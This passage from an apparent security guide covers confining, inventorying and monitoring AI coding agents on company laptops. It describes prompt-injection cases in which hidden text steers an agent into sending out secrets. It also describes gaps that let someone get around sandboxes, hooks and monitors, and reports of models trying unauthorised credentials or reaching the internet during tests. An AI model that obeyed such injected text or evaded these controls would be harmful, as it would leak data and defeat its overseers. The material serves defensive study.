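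Claude Code's sandbox meets most of the third requirement. It blocks writes to the harness's settings, hooks and skills even if a developer has approved the folder that contains them. But Anthropic's list of protected paths doesn't include CLAUDE.md in the project folder, which NVIDIA names as a file to protect. A library like the one that rewrote AGENTS.md could probably change CLAUDE.md unless the company also blocks writes to it.

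### A design for an agent that turns malicious

Lu and colleagues designed ClawLess, published in April 2026, to work without the model's cooperation. They assumed that an agent can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and that untrusted text will eventually turn the agent malicious.

A ClawLess policy covers items such as files, processes and network connections. It assigns permissions to three scopes: the monitor that enforces the policy, the agent, and a sandbox for scripts that the agent downloads or writes. The permissions are read, write, append, visible and no-execute. "Visible" lets the agent refer to a credential without reading it, much as a credential broker does. "No-execute" stops a scope from running a file itself, so the agent has to send outside scripts to the more restricted sandbox. If P(e, s) is the set of permissions that scope s has for item e, every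 policy must satisfy:

P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)

The sandbox can never have a permission that the agent lacks, and the agent can never have one that the monitor lacks. This is why the list has "no-execute" instead of "execute", since a more trusted scope should have tighter limits on running unknown code.

Rules can also depend on what the agent has already done:

Read ∈ P(file, Agent, t) ⇒ □¬Write ∈ P(socket, Agent)

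The symbol □ means "at all later times". After the agent reads a sensitive file at time t, it can no longer send data over an outgoing connection. A fixed policy would have to deny the agent either the file or the network from the start.

Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, checks that a configuration obeys these policies. ClawLess then translates the permissions into rules about system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system. gVisor separates the agent from the host's kernel. Small programs written for BPF, a Linux feature, intercept the agent's system calls and check them against the rules.

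Lu and colleagues don't report any tests of ClawLess against attacks, or measure its speed or how well agents work under it. The formal check covers the configuration but not the software that enforces it, which they assume has no flaws. They acknowledge that no software is flawless and try to keep the trusted part small. The rule about sensitive files also needs an exception on a laptop like the one in the example. The harness has to send data to the model provider after every step, so without an exception the agent would stop working as soon as it opened a sensitive file.

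### Enforcing the limits across a fleet

Developers can turn off a sandbox that gets in their way unless the company controls the setting. Claude Code and Codex both accept managed settings, which a company can deliver through MDM. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't change, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session. Sandbox rules therefore belong in the requirements.

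| Control | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Require the sandbox | Yes, but not on native Windows | Yes, by listing the permitted sandbox modes |
| Fix the list of network hosts | Yes | Yes, as an experimental feature |
| Block reads of credential files | Yes, with separate rules for commands and file tools | Yes, but on native Windows only for file tools |
| Limit MCP servers | Yes | Yes |
| Combine several sources of policy | Only if the company turns this on | Yes, setting by setting |

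To confine Claude Code, a company needs three settings: one that turns the sandbox on, one that stops Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't run, and one that stops it from rerunning commands outside the sandbox. Even with all three, developers can still add to the list of folders that commands may write to and the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. Anthropic lets companies lock the lists of network hosts and readable folders, but not these two.

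By default, Claude Code uses only the highest-ranked policy source and ignores most settings from the others. Settings from Anthropic's servers rank above those from MDM. If a company requires the sandbox through MDM and later sets an unrelated option on Anthropic's website, Claude Code may stop enforcing the sandbox requirement without warning. Claude Code's status command shows which source is in use. Claude Code also starts without the policy if the managed settings file is the only source and the developer's account can't read it.

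Codex can download requirements from OpenAI, but if the download fails and it has no valid saved copy, it continues without them. Delivering the requirements through MDM avoids this. For its own staff, OpenAI requires the sandbox and makes Codex get approval before connecting to an unfamiliar domain.

Microsoft (2026) describes policies in Intune, its MDM system, that can require agents on Windows to run in Microsoft Execution Containers and can set the agents' file access. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported in July that the containers were in early preview and could isolate a process or a whole session. Microsoft planned to add small virtual machines. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent already used the process isolation.

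A developer with administrator rights can get around much of this. Anthropic acknowledges that an administrator on the machine can edit the managed settings, and suggests that MDM redeploy them on a schedule. If MDM redeploys them every eight hours, an edit could last up to eight hours. An edit to the saved copy of server-delivered settings lasts only until the next successful download. An administrator can presumably edit Codex's system policy file too. On Windows, only an administrator can turn on the experimental agent accounts, and doing so turns them on for everyone who uses the computer.

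Managed settings for Claude Code also don't affect other tools. Even without administrator rights, a developer may be able to run a different agent or a script they wrote themselves. To prevent that, a company has to control which programs can run on the laptop.

### The limits on the example laptop

Suppose the company runs Claude Code, with its command sandbox turned on, in a virtual machine on the developer's laptop. The virtual machine shares only the project folder with the laptop and contains the company's managed settings. The agent needs the following access to fix the tests and open a pull request.

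| Resource | Commands | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Project folder | Read and write, except agent settings and instructions | Read and write, with the same exceptions |
| Temporary folder | Read and write | Read and write |
| Programming tools and system libraries | Read | Read |
| Claude Code's login and settings | None | Read, and write where needed |
| Cloud key and the rest of the developer's home folder | Absent | Absent |
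| Read-only copy of the package registry | Yes | No |
| Broker for GitHub | No | Yes |
| api.anthropic.com, claude.ai and platform.claude.com | No | Yes |

The last row lists the hosts that Claude Code uses to reach the model and renew the developer's login. Commands don't need these hosts and could use them, with an attacker's API key, to upload the company's code. The package registry is a read-only copy because a steered agent might otherwise publish the code there as a package. This setup also stops the agent from opening documentation on the web. Each site that the company allows makes the agent more useful but could also be used to leak data.

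A malicious MCP server that came with a plugin would run inside the virtual machine but outside the command sandbox. It could read the Claude login and the project's code, and might send them out through Anthropic's address using the attacker's key. It couldn't reach the cloud key or the developer's browser.

A steered agent would have less access than that server, but it could still change the project's code. It could hide a malicious command in the test script. If the developer then ran the tests in an ordinary terminal on the laptop, the command would run outside the virtual machine with the developer's full access. This attack requires no flaw in the sandbox. The developer can avoid it by running the project's code only inside the virtual machine and reading the changes before merging them. If the malicious change is merged, the company's build machines may run the same command with their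 own credentials.

An infostealer that the developer installs on the laptop with a doctored game runs outside the virtual machine, so none of these limits apply to it. It can still copy the cloud key from the home folder.

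## Finding the agents that run on managed devices

The limits on the example laptop cover only the agent that the company set up. If the developer also runs another agent, or a short script that runs a model's replies as commands, the company can't protect it without knowing it exists.

### Why the inventory comes first

When Pillar Security published the OpenCode flaw in October, an administrator with no record of OpenCode installations couldn't tell which laptops to update. After an infostealer infection, a company has to revoke the logins of every agent on the laptop, including those it never approved. Few companies have a complete list of the agents on their laptops. Canale and Soulis cite a Snyk study in which security teams knew of roughly a third of the AI software in use, though the study covered Snyk's own customers, who may not be typical.

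Canale and Soulis expect the gap to widen, because agents also create unapproved software. An agent may write a script, schedule it to run every night and install an MCP server for it. If the script calls a model, it may go on to create tools of its own. They describe this with a simple model:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) X(t) + ρ A(t)

X(t) is the number of unapproved tools in month t, and A(t) is the number of employees who use unapproved agents. Each of those employees creates ρ tools a month, and the company retires a share δ of all the tools each month. A share φ of the tools are agentic, and each of these creates σ more a month. If σφ is greater than δ, the number of tools grows exponentially even if employees stop creating them.

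In Canale and Soulis's illustration, ρ is 0.5 and σφ is 0.10. If the company retires 5% of the tools each month, the total eventually grows by about 5% a month and doubles every 14 months. If it retires 15%, the total levels off at 10 tools per employee. These numbers are invented, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, so the model doesn't show that any company has passed the threshold. Discovery matters in the model because, although people abandon some tools anyway, a company can deliberately retire only the ones it has found.

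### What network logs and software inventories miss

Companies often start with their network logs. The State University of New York's *AI Usage Discovery Process with Cloudflare ZTNA and CrowdStrike Exposure Management* (2026) tells staff to open a dashboard of network traffic and filter it for AI applications, then for MCP servers. The dashboard shows the last 24 hours by default, so staff who don't change the period will miss tools last used before then. The procedure pairs the dashboard with CrowdStrike's software on the devices.

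Network logs alone aren't enough to find every agent. They show a connection to Anthropic but not the program that opened it, so an approved copy of Claude Code and an unapproved script can look the same. A laptop at home may not send its traffic through the company's network, and a model that runs on the laptop creates no outside traffic. Discovery tools also depend on a catalogue of known services. Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 applications, and its tool can't discover any that aren't listed.

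Researchers have identified particular agents from the size and timing of encrypted traffic. This method requires a place on the network to record the traffic and a trained model for each agent. The result is a probability, and it does not show which program or user produced the traffic.

Software inventories use installation records and files on disk, so they find Cursor or Claude Desktop but not an agent written as a few dozen lines of Python, which has no installer. For that agent, the inventory lists only Python, which the company probably approved years ago. Inventories also don't show whether anyone uses the products they list.

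### Six layers of evidence

Canale and Soulis group the traces an agent can leave on a Windows computer into six layers. They compared Claude Code with a short Python script that stays connected to Anthropic's service and runs commands.

| Layer | Claude Code | Python script |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity (name, location, publisher) | Program found by its install path | None: the program is Python |
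| Running processes | Started two kinds of command shell | Started a command shell |
| Network connections | Connected to Anthropic's addresses | Connected to Anthropic's addresses |
| Installation records | Editor extension, npm package and launcher script | None |
| Configuration | Settings and data folders | None |
| History | Recent changes in its project history folder | None |

The script's two traces disappear when it stops. Windows may keep a record that Python ran, but that record doesn't identify the script as an agent. Claude Code's installation, configuration and history remain after the developer closes it, so a daily scan could still find it.

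Installed products can also be hard to recognise from their activity. DTEX, which sells insider-threat monitoring software, found in its *i³ Threat Advisory* that OpenClaw may run as one long-lived process that rarely starts a shell. Its files and settings are therefore better evidence that it is installed than its behaviour is.

### The behavioural twin

EDR software often catches unfamiliar malware by what it does, and an agent seems to have a recognisable pattern too: it keeps a connection to an online service and runs commands between messages. Canale and Soulis argue that this pattern isn't enough. They describe a running program p by two sets of features:

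x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

The behaviour β covers the processes the program starts and the number and timing of its connections. The identity ι covers names, such as those of the product, its publisher or the online service it contacts.

The Python script in the table could be changed to contact PyPI, the public index of Python packages, instead of Anthropic's service. It would contact PyPI at the same intervals and start the same shell, but it would not use a model. Canale and Soulis call the changed script the agent's behavioural twin. If a is the agent and b is the twin, then β(a) = β(b), so any detector f that uses only behaviour must give f(a) = f(b). It either flags both and raises a false alarm, or flags neither and misses the agent. Chen and colleagues made an argument of the same form about identical writes to a memory file.

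Canale and Soulis call the result trivial, and it is true by definition. How much it matters depends on how closely real agents resemble ordinary automation. They concede that real agents may differ in ways a better behavioural detector could use. For example, a model's reply arrives as a stream of small pieces, and an agent tends to run its next command just after the reply ends. The argument doesn't rule out a detector that uses such timing, and they didn't test one.

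A connection to a known model service isn't enough to identify an agent either, because a chat program and an agent may both connect to Anthropic. Canale and Soulis therefore look for a program that connects to a known model service and also acts on the computer.

### How the detector was tested

Agent Detector is an open-source Windows program with a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for online AI services. Linking a connection to a service is difficult because Windows lists the connection's numerical address but not the site's name, and many AI services share addresses with unrelated sites through a content delivery network. The detector can identify a connection to Anthropic by its address alone, because Anthropic publishes a range of addresses that only its own service uses. For most other providers, the detector checks the DNS cache, where Windows briefly keeps the site names it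 has looked up and their addresses.

Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads on one workstation, and repeated the set five times. Most of the agents kept a shell open and contacted a real service every five seconds with an invalid key, so no model ever replied. The components were AI software that isn't an agent by itself, such as an MCP server running alone. Three of the harmless workloads were behavioural twins, and most of the others were common developer tasks, such as installing an npm package or building a program.

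Agent Detector was compared with three simpler rules. The table counts a program as flagged if the detector caught it in at least three of the five runs.

| Detector | Agents found | Harmless workloads flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program names from the catalogue | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| Script interpreter with an encrypted web connection and a shell | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Any program with an encrypted web connection and a shell | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
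| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 |

The first rule could not detect the synthetic agents because none of them was a product in the catalogue. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation. The broader one also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer on the same workstation. Agent Detector reported all three AI components and flagged none of the harmless workloads.

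These results overstate how well Agent Detector works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They corrected the program twice after seeing its mistakes on these tests, once for a false alarm and once for agents behind content delivery networks. They also ran the scans seconds after each agent started, when the evidence was freshest. Even then, the program detected two of the agents in only three of the five runs. When they repeated the tests with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12 agents.

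The count of 12 also includes cases where the detector found a connection to a model but no shell. If the detector had required both, it would have found 10 agents, the same number as the broader behavioural rule, but still with no false alarms. Nine harmless workloads are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even if they had been a random sample of developers' work, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 34%. The experiment supports the argument about twins well, but its results can't be used to predict how many false alarms a company would get.

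### What the detector misses

Every detector in the test missed an agent inside Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, which runs Linux in a small virtual machine. Moving Claude Code into a virtual machine on the example laptop also hides it from a scan of Windows, so the company has to run discovery inside the virtual machine or keep a separate record of what it put there.

In DTEX's tests, agents running in containers were sometimes more visible to its monitoring software than OpenClaw installed directly on the computer. The software can't observe activity inside a container, but it could detect the programs that set up and controlled the container, because they ran on the host computer.

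The detector also missed an agent that reached its model through a relay, a server that forwards requests to a provider under a different name. The relay's address was written into the agent's code and wasn't in the catalogue. The detector did find a similar agent that declared its relay in an environment variable. A network log that relies on a catalogue would also miss an unknown relay, but a list of permitted hosts, like the one on the example laptop, would block it.

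Timing causes most of the other misses. An agent that ran for five seconds had finished before the scan. To measure a more typical case, Canale and Soulis ran an agent that contacted Anthropic every ten seconds and closed each connection five seconds later. They ran 40 scans at random intervals and found it in 15.

In normal use, the detector scans once an hour. At that detection rate, an agent that worked through an eight-hour day would have about a 98% chance of appearing in at least one scan, if the scans were independent. An agent that worked for only 20 minutes would have about a one-in-eight chance, because there is only a one-in-three chance that a scan would take place while it was running. These estimates apply to home-made agents that use Anthropic's service. A scan can find Claude Code from its files even when it isn't running.

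When a provider is behind a content delivery network, the detector can no longer link an agent to it once the provider's name leaves the DNS cache, which happened after one to five minutes. In three repetitions with four providers, all 12 agents stayed connected for six minutes, but the detector couldn't link any of them to its provider after 295 seconds. OpenAI's name stayed in the cache for 60 seconds at most. A script that opens one connection to OpenAI and keeps it open all afternoon would therefore be identifiable for up to a minute, and an hourly scan would have at most a 1 in 60 chance of identifying it. The chance is higher if another program looks up the same name.

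Continuous recording would avoid many of these gaps. Microsoft's Sysmon can log each new process, each network connection and each domain lookup, along with the program that made it. A rule could flag any program that looks up a model provider's domain and then starts a shell, however briefly it runs. Canale and Soulis suggest this but didn't test it, and a company would have to store and search much more data than with hourly scans, which take about 154 milliseconds each.

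### Discovery in Microsoft Defender

Many companies already have a simpler option in Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, an EDR product that can discover local agents. Microsoft (2026) announced on 1 May that this feature would support OpenClaw first. Shteinberg reported in June that it supported more than 20 agents, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Microsoft*, reported on 20 October that it recognised 60. The feature left preview on 29 October, according to Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026).

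Defender records an agent when it observes the agent's process running. Microsoft defines an agent as a combination of a user, a device and an agent type. Claude Code therefore counts once if one person runs it in 15 project folders on a laptop, while three different agents on the same laptop count as three. Another product could count each installation or session, so companies that compare totals need to check that the definitions match.

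The inventory shows each agent's version, its MCP servers and whether it approves its own actions. It also shows what the user's account can reach, which helps a company decide which agents to examine first. Shteinberg suggests a rule that alerts the security team when a new agent with a risky setting appears on the device of someone with privileged access. A company with thousands of agents would learn more from such a rule than from a count of them. The same inventory includes agents built on cloud platforms from Microsoft and some other companies. These agents leave no trace on a laptop.

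Discovery starts automatically on eligible devices. During the preview, Microsoft required a Plan 2 licence and Defender's antivirus in active mode, which normally excludes companies that use another antivirus product. Microsoft's documentation covered only Windows at that stage, but Shteinberg also listed macOS, so a company with many Macs should check that they appear.

Defender's main limit is that it looks for named products. Canale and Soulis found nothing in Microsoft's documentation about detecting other agents, such as the Python script. They compared the two systems' designs without running Defender in their experiment, so there is no measured comparison. Defender seems the better choice for known products, because Microsoft maintains the list and Defender doesn't wait for an hourly scan. A company whose developers write their own agents also needs a way to detect connections to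 model services.

### Informing users or blocking agents

A company that finds an unapproved agent can block it or tell the user about its policy. Agent Detector only tells the user. It opens a window that lists the agents it found and shows which ones the company has approved. The user has to tick a box and accept the policy, and the program logs which version of the text they accepted.

Canale and Soulis argue that most people who use unapproved agents mean well and may not know that a policy exists. They also argue that blocking too early pushes people towards personal devices, where the company can't see anything. According to Microsoft's guidance, however, its own discovery feature scans devices without notifying users. Microsoft also lets administrators block OpenClaw with a policy that, according to the company, stops common ways of running the program and can take from 15 minutes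 to 8 hours to reach a device.

Blocking is better than a notice when a tool has a serious unfixed flaw or a gateway is exposed to the internet, because a notice leaves the agent running with all of the developer's credentials. For an ordinary coding agent that the company hasn't yet reviewed, a notice that offers an approved alternative seems more useful, because a developer who loses a tool without a replacement has a reason to hide the next one. Canale and Soulis didn't test their notice on employees, so its effect on behaviour is unknown.

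The notice reappears at every scan until the agent is gone, which could mean eight times in a working day. People would probably start to accept it without reading, as they do with other repeated prompts. Showing it once for each new agent and each new policy version would be less tiring. The log is also weak evidence that a person read the notice, because any program running under the user's account, including the agent, can write the same entry.

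### The privacy of employees

Software that reports which agents a person uses also monitors that person. Agent Detector records the names of tools and services but not prompts, conversations or the contents of files. It records that a variable holding an API key exists but does not save the key. Even so, an hourly record of active agents shows over time when someone works, so the company has to decide how long to keep the records and who may search them. Removing user names from a report does little to hide whose activity it shows, because most laptops have only one user.

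Some products collect much more. DTEX recommends monitoring the prompts people give their agents, and its software can capture the full text of messages sent to OpenClaw when they appear in the command that starts it. Capturing this text can help an investigation into data theft, but it is hard to justify for a routine inventory, which only needs to establish whether OpenClaw is present.

Canale and Soulis expect most private employers to rely on their legitimate interest in securing their systems as the legal basis for monitoring under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Consent is a weak basis because employees can rarely refuse freely, so accepting the notice doesn't count as consent. The employer must also tell staff about the monitoring and collect no more data than it needs. A program that checks every laptop each hour probably also requires a formal impact assessment.

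French law also requires employers to inform employees before using such a tool, and those with at least 50 employees must first consult the works council. Canale and Soulis recommend starting with a silent phase that records agents without showing notices, so that the company can correct false alarms and complete its list of approved tools. In France, the employer must meet these legal requirements before even the silent phase begins.

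## Detecting abnormal behaviour by an agent

A company's inventory shows that Claude Code runs on the example laptop, but not whether an attacker used hidden text to take over this afternoon's session. To find out, someone has to compare what the agent did with what it should have done.

### What counts as abnormal

An action can fall outside the agent's permissions, its task or its usual pattern. Ordinary software can check permissions. The sandbox can record each command it blocks, and the broker can record each request it refuses. A session that tries to open the cloud key file ten times is worth investigating. But an attack that stays within the agent's permissions won't appear in these records.

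Comparing an agent's actions with its task can catch abnormal behaviour that permission checks miss. If the developer asked the agent to fix failing tests, sending a file of passwords to an unknown website is wrong even if the agent's permissions allow it. But the detector must then know what the developer asked for, and people write vague requests, such as "Get the build working", that could justify almost any command.

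A detector can compare each session with a record of which hosts an agent usually contacts, which programs it starts and how much data it sends. This does not require interpreting the task. However, the detector will raise an alarm when a developer starts a new project, and it will miss an attacker whose activity matches the record. Similarly, a detector that monitors the size of writes to the memory file can miss a harmful edit of ordinary size.

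A company can look for signs of abnormal behaviour at the agent's hooks, in the operating system's records, and at the services that accept the agent's credentials.

### Checks at the agent's hooks

Microsoft Defender can inspect a local agent's work while the agent runs, using the hooks that agents such as Claude Code provide. According to Microsoft, the harness passes text to Defender at three points in the agent's loop, and Defender scans it for prompt injection before the agent continues.

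| Check | What Defender receives | What it might find on the example laptop |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | The developer's message | Hidden instructions in a bug report that the developer pasted |
| Before a tool call | The proposed command or request | A command that would post the cloud key file to a website |
| After a tool call | The tool's reply | Hidden text in a web page that the agent opened |

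In Microsoft's example, a coding agent opens a project's documentation, where hidden text instructs it to read a local file of secrets and post the contents to an outside address. Defender finds the instruction in the tool's reply and blocks the action before any data leaves.

Defender's checks can run in block mode or audit mode, or be turned off. In block mode, Defender stops the action, notifies the user in the agent's window and through Windows, and sends the security team an alert. In audit mode, it lets the action continue and only raises an alert. Microsoft grades alerts in block mode from low to critical, but marks every alert in audit mode as informational. It recommends auditing a few devices for one to two weeks, extending the audit to more devices, and blocking only once the alerts prove accurate. The setup guide gives no detection rate or false positive rate, so a company would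 learn them from this trial. A real attack during the trial would succeed, and someone would have to read the informational alerts in the log to notice it.

The feature first supported Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. The security blog jeffreyappel.nl also lists the Copilot app, the code mode of Claude Desktop, and the VS Code extensions for Copilot and Claude Code. For some agents without hooks, including OpenClaw and the chat mode of ChatGPT Desktop, Defender can instead inspect the network traffic between the agent and its model. This doesn't work for programs that use HTTP/3, a newer web protocol, or certificate pinning, in which a program accepts only certificates specified in advance and so rejects intercepted connections. Shteinberg wrote in June that support for Codex was coming soon, but neither list includes it.

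The feature was still in preview and needed Windows, Defender as the active antivirus, and Microsoft's beta updates, so the blog advises using it only on a few test devices.

Like an approval prompt, a hook check doesn't cover what a command does once it starts. If a malicious test sent the cloud key to an attacker and printed "all tests passed", both the command and its output would look harmless, and Defender's ordinary EDR functions would have to catch the theft. Hook checks look for injected instructions, so they may also miss an agent that oversteps without them.

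CrowdStrike, which also sells EDR, uses the same hooks. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* describes adding a block of text to Claude Code's settings file, which lets the product check and block prompts and tool activity. A steered agent that can edit the developer's settings could delete the block, so a company should put it in the managed settings. Microsoft's tamper protection guards Defender's equivalent setting against unauthorised changes.

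### Joining model traffic to system events

The hook checks examine what the model proposes, and the operating system's records show what happened. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Linux monitoring program that collects both kinds of evidence from outside the agent and joins them, without hooks or changes to the harness. The program uses eBPF, the extended form of the Linux feature that ClawLess uses to intercept system calls.

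The traffic between an agent and its model is encrypted, but the harness handles the text before encryption and after decryption. AgentSight attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt this traffic in libraries such as OpenSSL, and copies the unencrypted text there. It also records when the agent, or any program the agent started, launches a process, opens a file or makes a network connection. A filter in the kernel discards events from all other programs, which keeps the volume of data manageable.

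AgentSight then links each event to a model reply in three ways.

1. Process lineage: AgentSight records which process started which, so it can trace a download program back through a shell to Claude Code.
2. Timing: it links an event to a model reply that arrived shortly before it, using a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
3. Matching arguments: if the reply contained a file name, web address or command, AgentSight looks for the same text in the system calls that follow.

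Each of these methods can connect events that another misses. If a developer takes ten seconds to approve a command, it runs after the timing window has closed, but its text still matches the model's reply. If the command runs a malicious test that opens a key file, the model's reply won't contain the file's name, and only the process lineage connects the reply to the file access.

To compare the agent's actions with its task, AgentSight then has a second language model read the joined record. This model is instructed to act as a security analyst and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

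Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on one prompt injection. They told an agent to download and build a program whose README file pointed to a web page. Hidden text on the page led the agent to read /etc/passwd, the Linux file that lists a computer's user accounts, and send it to a collection server, as if this were a step in the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model returned a high score for an attack and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal.

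The monitor also detected an agent that kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments. In another trial it tracked six coding agents working on one project, and the 3,153 merged events showed that the agents were blocking each other over locked files. These faults are wasteful but not malicious, and a company that uses AgentSight would have to distinguish them from attacks.

The injection test shows that the joined record can contain enough evidence to recognise an attack. The test included only one attack, so it can't show how often the second model would recognise one, and Zheng and colleagues report no trial of how often it would flag a harmless session. The second model also reads text that the attacker wrote, so the attacker could hide text aimed at that model too. It analyses events only after they happen, so the file in the test had already gone by the time anyone could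 have read the verdict.

The researchers measured the cost by running Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average slowdown is 2.9%, which few developers would notice. The individual figures are rough because each task ran only three times and the model's reply time varies. They also exclude the cost of having a second model read every session. AgentSight also collects every prompt and reply, so it raises the same privacy questions as DTEX's capture of messages to OpenClaw, on a larger scale.

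### Watching how credentials are used

The services that accept an agent's credentials can detect a theft even if nothing on the laptop detected it. The usual sign is a token being used from a new device. Okta sells a feature that rechecks a session whenever its network address or device changes, or when another security product reports a risk. An administrator can then end the user's sessions across the company's applications.

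Flagging new network addresses works best for an agent on a server, whose address rarely changes. A developer's laptop moves between home, office and train, so a new address is much weaker evidence of theft. Someone who steals the agent's credentials can also disguise their own device and location. An agent steered by an attacker keeps its usual address, so this check doesn't detect it.

Canary credentials let a company detect misuse without judging what is normal. A canary is a fake secret that nobody has a reason to use, so any use of it is suspicious. The company could place a second cloud key beside the real one on the example laptop. This key would belong to an empty account with no permissions, and the cloud service would raise an alarm when someone tried it. An infostealer would copy both keys. If a buyer ran the whole stolen log through an automatic checker, this would set off the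 alarm, and the company would know to revoke every credential on the laptop.

An agent may also set off a canary credential, which is planted to detect theft. Coding agents tend to try alternatives when something fails, so one whose usual key is rejected might try the canary. That would be a false alarm about theft, but the company would still want to know that its agent uses credentials nobody gave it.

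Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, a workshop paper from the University of California, Santa Cruz, put canaries in the text that the model reads and searched its output for them. They give a simple formula for the chance of catching an attacker who gets the agent to reveal one credential:

Pr(detect) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here m is the number of real credentials the model can see, k is the number of canaries, and β is the chance that the output scanner misses a leaked canary. The formula assumes that the attacker can't tell canaries from real credentials and picks one at random. In the paper's tests the scanner caught 99% of single leaked canaries, so β is about 0.01. If the model can see the three credentials on the example laptop, adding three canaries gives about a 50% chance of detection, and adding nine gives 74%. Canaries also work well with a broker. If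 the broker holds all the real credentials, the model can see only canaries, so m is zero and the chance rises to 99%.

The formula fails if the attacker can recognise the real key, for instance because a settings file labels it as the production database password. Canaries must also look real. Chauhan and Revankar generated theirs from statistics on which characters follow each other in each type of credential, and added random noise to the counts to limit the influence of any single real secret. They checked the output with several statistical tests and a small neural network, but these checks don't prove that no attacker could tell the canaries from real credentials.

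### Signals inside the model

A scanner that searches an agent's output for a key will miss the key if the model encodes it or reveals it in pieces. Chauhan and Revankar tried to detect encoding before the model writes anything by reading its activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text.

The probe reads activations from the last quarter of the model's layers at the end of the prompt, just before the model replies. It doesn't read them at the position of the secret because each token in models of this kind can draw only on earlier tokens. Activations at a secret near the start of the text therefore can't reflect a malicious request that follows it. For each layer, the probe measures how far the activations lie from their average for 500 harmless prompts, and a small network turns these distances into a decision.

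On Qwen-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the probe did much better than methods that read the text.

| Method | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text search | 0.73 | 8% |
| Approximate text search | 0.80 | 11% |
| LlamaGuard (a safety classifier from Meta) | 0.85 | 18% |
| Comparison of meaning | 0.90 | 9% |
| Activation probe | 0.998 | 1.5% |

AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt, not the share of attacks it catches. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe's AUROC was 0.998, but on a separate mixture of public prompt injection tests it caught 88% of attacks. The whole system, which adds canaries and other checks, caught 94% of them, with a false positive rate of 1.8%.

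Chauhan and Revankar describe these as controlled results that are weak evidence about real deployments. They knew where the credentials were in their tests, and they didn't test whether a probe trained on one model works on another. The probe also needs access to the model's internals, which a company using Claude Code or Codex doesn't have, so only Anthropic or OpenAI could run one for it. For models reached through an online service, the rest of the system caught 71%.

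To catch a secret that leaks in pieces, the paper's system keeps a running total across the conversation. After each reply, a trained scorer tries to pick out the true secret from 16 decoys. The more the reply helps the scorer choose, the more bits the system adds to the total. With 17 candidates, one reply can add at most log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. The system blocks the reply when the total reaches a budget of 10 bits, which takes at least three replies. An attacker who extracts a whole key in one reply stays under the budget, so the probe or the canaries have to catch that leak.

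The test consisted of 50 invented conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight small leaks. The running total caught 90% of them, on average by the ninth turn, and blocked no harmless conversations. LlamaGuard, judging one turn at a time, caught 12%, and searching for canaries caught 6%. The 50 conversations aren't a random sample of real attacks, and even if they were, 45 successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 78% to 97%. The attacks that got through leaked early and ended before the total reached the budget. An attacker could also restart the session to reset the total, unless the company stores it between sessions.

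Neither method examined the structured calls that an agent makes to its tools, which Chauhan and Revankar call a severe blind spot. For a coding agent, this gap matters more than any of the percentages, because a steered agent on the example laptop would most likely send the key out in a command.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a large company runs 40,000 agent sessions a day and attackers steer 4 of them. Its detector catches 95% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it catches 3.8 attacks and raises about 400 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

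These numbers are invented, but the effect holds whenever attacks are rare. If p is the share of sessions that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

With p at 1 in 10,000, improving the detection rate from 95% to 100% changes almost nothing. Only the false positive rate matters much.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
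|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 400 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 40 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 49% |

If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alarm, 400 alarms take 67 hours, which is more than a full day's work for eight people. The team would stop reading the alarms. Automatic blocking removes that work, but it interrupts harmless tasks for about 400 developers a day, and some of them will look for a way to turn the detector off.

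A false positive rate can also sound low because it is measured over units smaller than a session. The activation probe wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. A tool that checks the user's prompt and then the text before and after each of 50 tool calls makes 101 checks in a session. If each check had a false positive rate of 1.5% and the errors were independent, 78% of harmless sessions would raise at least one alarm. To keep the rate for whole sessions at 1%, the rate for each check would have to be about 0.01%. Vendors that quote a false positive rate should therefore state whether it is per prompt, per check, per session or per some other unit.

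Requiring two detectors to agree greatly reduces false alarms if their mistakes are unrelated. In that case, two detectors like the one in the example would leave 4 false alarms a day and still catch 3.6 of the 4 attacks on average. But their mistakes are probably related, because a harmless session that does something odd, such as reading a password store, is likely to trigger both. A canary is a better second signal because ordinary work seldom touches it.

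Attacks can be much rarer than 1 in 10,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic searched transcripts of its own model runs and found four incidents in which a model had got onto the open internet during a security test. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 4.8 million of those transcripts.

### The dispute over EDR

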